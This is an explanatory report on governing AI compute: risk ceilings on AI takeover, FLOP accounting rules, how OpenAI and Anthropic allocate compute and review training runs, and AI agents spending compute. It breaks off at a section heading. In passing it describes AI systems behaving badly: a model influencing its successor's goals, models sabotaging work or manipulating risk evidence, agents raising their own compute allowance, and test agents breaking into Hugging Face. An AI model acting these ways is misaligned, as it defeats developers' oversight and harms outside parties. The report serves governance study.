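The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government regulate risk directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors with employee-level access to each company. The assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a ceiling.

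In the group's example, companies going at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the US ahead of China. With three leading companies, that is a risk of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

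A monthly ceiling does not limit the total. If the months are independent, three companies at 1 per cent each have a combined chance of causing a takeover of

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42 per cent

over 18 months. If regulation stretched the same progress over 30 months, the total would be about 60 per cent, and the ceiling would have to fall to about 0.57 per cent a month to keep it at 40.

Unlike compute shares, a risk ceiling lets a company choose whatever measures reduce risk most. It could use a less efficient but safer kind of model, pay for closer monitoring, or withdraw a model that it caught trying to influence its successor's goals. A company with a strong safety case could also move faster. For these reasons, Zvi Mowshowitz is more interested in requiring safety cases than in the other options, although he expects this requirement to be harder to implement.

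The approach depends entirely on assessors' risk estimates, which nobody can test against past takeovers. METR's review of several companies gives no numerical estimate of risk. Companies would press assessors to lower their figures, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. Fixed compute shares apply equally to every frontier company, and violations are easier to prove.

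### Objections to imposing the shares

One reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that slowing US companies would give China the lead. The group estimates the US lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain from a US halt at only about six months. The AI Futures Project also argues that fast progress may not protect the lead while American companies' security is too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing their models. A large minimum for outside customers could work against the plan here, since wider sales give foreign companies more model output to train on.

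The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that the government encourage companies to shift compute from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications, and making AI and society safer, but only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of serious risk. This has few drawbacks if the risks never appear, but someone has to recognise the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project would also wait for a threshold, Automated Coder, before requiring the full shares. Its staff disagree about whether to slow development sharply before then, but all favour a moderate trial now. They consider a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent the most useful starting point.

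The group believes the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A reader replied that no federal statute mentions how companies allocate compute, and that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more. The reader estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years, so enforcement might begin well after Automated Coder. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third reader agreed that no current law covers the proposal and wanted someone to draft a bill now, so that Congress could adopt it after the next serious incident.

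## Measuring compute and estimating what a cap achieves

A law that caps training runs or divides a developer's compute needs a rule for counting FLOP. The total for a single model can differ by a factor of two or more, depending on how much computation beyond the final training run the rule includes.

### What belongs in the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer spends on a project. That includes failed runs, versions of the model that the developer trained and then dropped, synthetic data, and the training of teacher models, whose output helps to train another model (a technique called distillation). All this work contributes to the finished model, but a developer facing a limit has a reason to leave it out. The paper cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct development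 costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learnt.

Casper and colleagues exempt two things from the compute count. The first is models and data that other people have released for free, because the compute behind them is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. Regulators might still count anything the developer itself released in the six months before the project began. The second is work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check.

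Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) draw the boundary more narrowly in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. They count compute that directly updates the final model's weights, and compute that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. The attempts a model makes during RL training therefore count, and generating them can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which learnt the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 540 times as much compute to search for a move as to train on it.

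Under their rule, discarded branches don't count, because they contribute to research in general. Reusable synthetic data doesn't count either, partly because an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given dataset. However, they acknowledge that the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that improve a model before release, which suggests this data should count.

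The table applies four rules to a hypothetical project, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining for reporting thresholds.

| Work | Pretraining only | Erben and colleagues | The same, plus synthetic data | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the final model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| RL training, including the model's attempts | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
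| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Writing reusable data with the teacher | – | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Discarded branches | – | – | – | 3.0 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | – | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **6.0** | **7.7** | **8.5** | **15.3** |

If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the project exceeds it by about half under the last rule and stays within it under the others. The rules also differ in how they treat safety work. Casper and colleagues exempt refusal training so that a limit does not discourage it, but Erben and colleagues count it because safety techniques often improve capabilities too, and the two are hard to separate.

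The widest count includes the same compute more than once when one teacher helps to train several models. If the teacher's 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is added to the totals for three models, those totals include 12.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for work that took 4.0 × 10²⁵. A quarterly limit on all R&D compute avoids this because nobody has to decide which model an experiment belonged to. All 15.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used by the developer in the example would count. Under any narrower rule, a developer can arrange for some of its work not to count.

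### Two ways to measure a run

Developers can work out a run's FLOP from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation. They can also work it out from the model:

FLOP = 6 × N × D

Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

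Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They propose that developers report both figures and that the official total be their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If one method gave 8 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.12 × 10²⁶, the official total would be about 9.5 × 10²⁵. They would also let developers leave out minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

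These margins are acceptable when a threshold only triggers reporting or tests, but under a ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, whether this run was legal would depend on the choice of method.

The hardware method captures everything the chips do, so it suits a broad count of compute, though it cannot show how much went to each technique. The formula can provide that breakdown, but checking it requires details of the model and its data that developers usually keep secret.

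### When a developer knows a run will cross a threshold

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore tried to establish when a developer knows this:

| Stage | Time before training | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months | Maximum compute available and a rough model size |
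| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months | The design, the amount of data and a preliminary plan |
| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks | Tested settings and a better estimate of compute |
| Committing chips to the run | Days to 2 weeks | The final configuration |

The study recommends notification when the developer commits the chips, because by then the estimate is reliable and the developer has not yet spent most of the compute. The study's dates are approximate. Elsewhere it says that developers would typically be certain one to three weeks before pretraining and settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before. Little public information exists, and the study relies partly on informal conversations with company staff.

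A few weeks' notice could be enough to arrange inspectors, but it comes long after the developer has contracted for the chips. A board that meets only quarterly would need to hear about the run at the design stage and accept a less certain estimate.

Some developers may move to continuous training, updating a model without a clear beginning or end. For these cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect will cross the threshold within a set time.

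### Checking a declared total

A regulator could compare the developer's hardware figure with its formula figure, and both with the electricity the run used. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a comparison might not reveal that a run declared at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP had used 1.6 × 10²⁶. A developer could also falsify all its figures consistently.

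Cloud companies record how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which provides separate evidence of the size of a run. The records give only an upper limit, since some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. The evidence is also weaker when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as Google's do. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would need help from other governments.

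A regulator could also suspect a breach if a model did much better on tests than its declared compute would suggest. But a better training method could produce the same result. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a developer that used six times its declared compute could look like one whose methods were a year ahead of its competitors'. The comparison can help a regulator decide where to investigate, but it cannot prove a breach.

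Finding a run that nobody declared is even harder. Regulators could keep a map of large clusters, protect whistleblowers and require cloud companies to identify their largest customers. Chips that securely log their own work would help with both declared and undeclared runs, but the technology is not ready. If a single company cooperates, an embedded evaluator who can read its scheduler's records would remove much of the uncertainty.

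### What researchers could still discover under a cap

Even a perfectly enforced cap on training leaves researchers free to look for methods that need less compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute that search takes. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Scher and colleagues. He listed 36 pretraining techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including techniques inherited from earlier versions. For each technique, he added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

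He considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a researcher may use in a period, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher may own and use, for example to the speed of five H100s. Someone under a hardware cap can still complete a large calculation by running the chips for longer.

The two caps block different techniques. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop on one machine with eight older chips, so both example caps would have allowed it. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed almost no FLOP but used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have stopped it. Nine of the 36 techniques used negligible FLOP, in many cases because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and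 can be tested without training a whole model.

Barnett found that about half of the techniques would have remained discoverable under a FLOP cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This supports his MIRI colleagues' view that a low training cap also needs restrictions on research into more efficient methods.

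Among techniques that used more than negligible FLOP, the compute used in experiments for a new technique grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If both trends continue, the median technique in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. A cap at those levels might then slow research. But 10²⁴ FLOP is the total for all of a paper's experiments, so a cap of that size on each run would restrict research much less.

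Barnett's sample contains only past successes, so it leaves out the compute spent on failures. It also leaves out later tests at larger scale, the earlier research each paper built on, post-training methods, and anything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic developed in secret. These omissions could make a cap look less effective than it would be. On the other hand, researchers had little reason to save compute in the sampled experiments. Under a cap they would run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier, so some techniques that appear blocked would probably still have been developed.

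The study also gives every technique equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and co-authors comparing Transformers with an older design. Most of the efficiency gain came from the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher under a strict cap could therefore have discovered the Transformer without getting most of its benefit.

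### How a fixed cap loosens

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap of C allows what used to take

C × gᵗ

The table shows the effect on a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows how far a regulator would have to lower the cap each quarter to keep the permitted ability constant.

| Yearly gain | Equivalent after two years | Time until equivalent to 10²⁷ | Cut needed each quarter |
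|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 25 months | 24% |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 15 months | 36% |
| 16× | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 10 months | 50% |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 7 months | 64% |

The threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues relied on comes from pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about fourfold and an estimate of about threefold by Gundlach and co-authors. Other studies of recent models give higher figures.

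Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they looked at three families of Llama models, each made with the same methods at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

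The result depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama families give annual gains of 4x and 5x, the third gives 20x, and the full range is 1x (no gain) to 50x. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing AI ability falls. For each of several scores on a combined test index, its author drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Taking other research into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

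The individual lines in the full post range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on only two or three models. A commenter argued that Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 had distorted the result because both used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Removing them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The commenter accepted the correction but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests. Even so, the commenter forecast a fall of about 13-fold in a year for one score.

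The right estimate depends on where the cap is set. Developers catch up faster partly by distilling more capable models. If a government set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could learn from the many larger models that already exist, so the higher estimates would be relevant. If the cap were above every existing model, developers could not use distillation to surpass the best model it allowed, so the lower estimates would be a better guide.

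The rule for counting compute also affects how fast a cap loosens. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. This appears to be a 33-fold gain in efficiency if only the small model's training counts, but including the teacher's training brings the total to 103 per cent of the original and removes the gain. The wide count that Casper and colleagues favour would therefore make a cap loosen more slowly, at least where developers have to train their own teacher models.

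Epoch AI's best guess for the overall gain is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. A cap might loosen more slowly than any of these figures imply. Epoch AI points out that researchers measured the gains while training runs were growing, and that some methods work better at larger scale. If a cap stopped runs from growing, part of the measured gain might stop too. Gains from better training data, which probably explain much of the progress, would depend less on scale.

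Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. As a rough estimate, a cap that froze the size of the largest runs would therefore have slowed progress by a little less than half. The slowdown could have been anywhere from a tenth to four fifths, because the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

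A regulator could keep adjusting the limit, raising or lowering it depending on the limit's purpose. Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. Because the compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, they propose raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. A cap meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would have to fall as compute became more effective. At a sixfold yearly gain, the compute it allowed would become about 2.4 times as effective between six-monthly reviews.

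## How developers allocate and review their own compute

Until a regulator limits compute or training-run budgets, a developer's managers decide how much compute each team gets, and the company's safety policy determines when someone has to check a model. Outsiders know more about the safety policies than about how compute is allocated, because companies publish the policies.

### How OpenAI divides its chips

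Brockman, OpenAI's president, described in 2025 how the company allocates compute. Top management splits it between research and products. Research leaders then divide their share among projects, and a small team moves chips between them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that managers reassess the budgets every quarter. Researchers who start something new between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, which is capacity beyond their budget.

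Flex requests resemble the procedure Harris and Raviv studied, but a well-founded request at OpenAI can still fail because another team needs the same chips. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the company had been short of compute for many years. Every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and he said the most intense discussions inside OpenAI were about allocation.

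These steps divide chips among teams, but none of them limits total training compute. Moving chips between projects could also change the original split. Suppose top management gives 500,000 chips to research and 500,000 to products, and customers leave 150,000 of the product chips idle for eight hours every night. If training jobs borrow the idle chips, research gains the equivalent of 50,000 chips around the clock, putting it 10 per cent over its budget. A board would miss this if it saw only the quarterly allocation and not the scheduler's records.

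Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Managers dividing a quarter's compute are therefore working largely with a total the company set more than a year earlier. Anthropic does not disclose how it splits this shared pool. At Google and Meta, the parent company must first decide how many of its chips the AI lab gets.

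### The pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a researcher at the company.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but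 one source said the shortage prevented its more ambitious work.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing its creation.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied to Leike in a public post. They thanked him, said safety work had to keep up with each new model, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. The parts of the post that Kahn quotes give no figure for the team's compute.

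Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have had grievances. Leike's public account supports their claim of a shortage but does not give a percentage. Five sources said access to compute became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a director, voted to dismiss Altman, whom the company soon reinstated. But another said the team had lacked compute from the start. Several thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win an argument over chips.

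It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the exact terms of its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody ever gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table compares these readings for a company that starts with 100 units of compute and doubles its total every year. Each percentage is a share of the company's total compute in that year.

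| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20 |

Even on the most generous reading, a fifth of the original fleet is only 2.5 per cent of the total after three years. OpenAI grew faster than this. Its power capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, so a fifth of its 2023 capacity was about 2 per cent of its 2025 capacity. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips that the company had ordered but not yet received.

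On the last reading in the table, OpenAI could have given the team 1 per cent in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team. The sources are therefore stronger evidence that the team got little compute than that OpenAI broke the literal wording of its promise. A promise of 5 per cent of all chip-hours in each quarter would have left much less room for argument, because the scheduler's records would have revealed a shortfall within three months.

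OpenAI has since committed compute to safety in a different way. Its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If this means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. As long as the company makes monitoring a condition of that work, managers can't easily cut its compute while the work continues. Monitoring also grows automatically with the fleet. But it finds problems in present models, whereas the Superalignment team was looking for methods that would work on much more capable ones. OpenAI is also increasing the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason and act, according to *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (The Free Press Journal).

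### Who can stop a training run

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides. The board of directors can reverse that decision. The group can therefore advise against a training run but cannot stop one itself.

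OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety reviews between the stages of a model's development, from research through internal use to release. Staff may refer decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees them. The wording suggests referral is optional. If so, a review depends on a manager who may want the run to continue.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues for a stricter arrangement, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. This would reverse the usual default, because training would stop unless someone had made the case for continuing. OpenAI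 was still working on the framework that would turn these guidelines into rules, and it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

Anthropic gives much of this work to a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees its safety policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let employees report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously. Under that version, if the company could not introduce required safeguards immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its current policy as similar to the earlier ones.

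The chief executive and the board are above the officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can appoint a majority of the directors and advises leadership on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust gained further powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to the policy. It can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approves the choice of reviewers, and must receive regular briefings.

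None of these powers lets the trust halt a run directly. It could appoint directors who would, but a large run can finish in a month, probably before new directors could take their seats and decide. The trust's control over the board also has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He thinks the trust is good for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

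Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous ability. Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council then review and approve the plan. A council could presumably withhold approval until the plan included a pause.

The safety reviews at all three companies start mainly from evidence about what a model can do or how it behaves. The reviewers might never learn that a research team had used three times its compute budget on a model with no worrying test results. If a board wanted the review bodies to enforce a compute budget as well, it would have to send them the scheduler's records and make exceeding the budget a reason to meet.

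Internal reviewers also depend on executives for their staff and position. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, management can reorganise an internal team but not an outside body. The Verge's *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* reports that a series of departures and reorganisations has concentrated power under Brockman. That could speed up compute decisions, but it probably also leaves fewer senior people who can defend a safety team's request when he disagrees.

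### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. Effective compute is the number of FLOP adjusted for better methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a run that uses it counts as twice as much effective compute as an older run with the same number of FLOP.

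This trigger makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and the largest runs use four times as much compute, effective compute grows 24-fold. A fourfold increase then takes about five months. If the size of runs stayed the same, the same increase would take about nine months.

The policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would detect warning signs while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, the warning sign would appear just after a test at 1 unit of effective compute. The next test would come at 4 units and the danger would begin at about 6, so Anthropic would still have time to act before effective compute grew by another half.

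Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict abilities with that much confidence. It had also finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

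Relaxing the deadline may have been a reasonable correction, but the same company had set the deadline, missed it and judged the consequences. An outside body might have reached the same conclusion, and people would have had more reason to trust it.

The thresholds became harder to test as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on the threshold decision alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

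Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced much of the earlier structure. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it drops the unilateral promise to stop if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

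A clarification in April 2026 stated that the company can pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. But a board member or employee who wants to stop a run can no longer point to a rule that obliges the company to stop, so they have to persuade management that stopping is the better choice.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, about the change and about Anthropic's heavy use of compute to speed up AI research. Amodei answered Calvin with examples of costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including delaying its Mythos model. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees telling him to treat the earlier policy as an explicit commitment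 and hold the company to it. Others disputed how firm the commitment had been.

Defenders can also point to results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's own account of the rewrite, says the old policy showed that stricter safeguards were feasible, since the company activated them in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But these are benefits of setting an example, and they don't show whether Anthropic would have stopped an important training run when the policy required it.

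Anthropic's current policy relies on two kinds of document. In Risk Reports, the company explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. In Frontier Safety Roadmaps, it sets public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outside researchers it paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

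Anthropic says that in its Risk Reports it weighs costs and benefits from the perspective of the world at large, which in principle addresses the problem of a developer ignoring harm to outsiders. However, the company also gains from the training runs it is weighing. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as describing a business that depends on using AI to improve AI and would lose to rivals without it. A manager who accepts that will find it hard to conclude that a large training run isn't worth the risk.

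Anthropic considers the policy's threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the company's example, compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year, equal to two ordinary years of progress. The company would not count the extra speed if it came only from buying more chips. A rapid expansion of its computing capacity could therefore bring the same dangerous abilities just as soon without crossing this threshold.

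### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

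Whether this is sensible depends on how the dangers from different models combine. Suppose an unprotected model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a protected one has a 1 per cent chance, and a rival has already released an unprotected model. If the only danger is a criminal who will use whichever unprotected model is available, the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent whether or not OpenAI keeps its safeguards. If the two models could each cause a disaster independently, the chance is about 11 per cent with OpenAI's safeguards and 19 per cent without them.

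The argument for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest for misuse that a rival's model already makes easy. It is much weaker for a training run, because careful containment at one company, such as OpenAI, prevents the damage its own model would do if it escaped, even if other companies train carelessly.

Anthropic's policy commits it to some steps regardless of what others do, and to following the stricter industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If two companies adopted this second rule, neither would have to act until it could check on the other, so the commitment has little force without some means of verification, such as outside auditors.

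Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to pauses. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the company's June 2026 call for a system that would let leading developers in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads. This is a strong objection to stopping for a year, but it hardly applies to a two-week hold to repair a containment system, because so short a hold would not erase a lead of several months.

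### AI agents that spend compute

Research managers now delegate some of their work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Agents use compute whenever they run, and those working on AI research can also start experiments that use more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure measures research work and does not show how much of the research compute Claude decided how to spend, because one large training run chosen by a person can use more compute than thousands of small experiments led by an agent.

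Agents can also use a lot of compute without training anything. An interview listing on CEOInterviews.AI, *Greg Brockman*, mentions that OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent had used one H100 for a week, the work would have taken 1.68 million chip-hours and cost about $3.4 million at $2 an hour. A quarterly limit on all research compute would have covered this work, but a training-run cap would not have, because it was inference.

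Giving each agent a compute allowance may not limit total use if agents can start other agents. Suppose a manager lets one agent start ten more, each of which can start another ten. If every agent gets its own 1,000 chip-hours, the 111 agents can use 111,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. The scheduler could prevent this by making every new agent draw on the allowance of the agent that started it, so that the whole group shares the original 1,000.

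Human supervision is also becoming scarce. The Next Web reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review time has become the constraint. The same could happen with experiments. If agents proposed 500 a day and staff could properly examine 50, managers would have to leave most experiments waiting, approve them with little thought, or reserve human review for the largest. Reviewing only the largest works if agents can't split a large experiment into small ones.

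Under its policy, Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles for Claude. A review board could use these logs to see which agent started each job and on whose authority. But Anthropic also warns in the policy that, once AI can automate research, models may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. A board that relied on one model to audit another would need a way to check the auditing model, especially if both came from the same training process.

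A scheduler can enforce a fixed compute allowance without anyone having to judge an agent's intentions, as long as the agent cannot change the scheduler's code or obtain someone else's login. Access to both needs the same protection as the model's weights. An agent that could raise its own allowance would effectively have no budget and could use a great deal of compute before the next quarterly review.

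## Training runs that developers held back in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training. Most of these holds lasted between 11 days and several weeks, and each company decided when to lift its own.

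### OpenAI's holds in July and August

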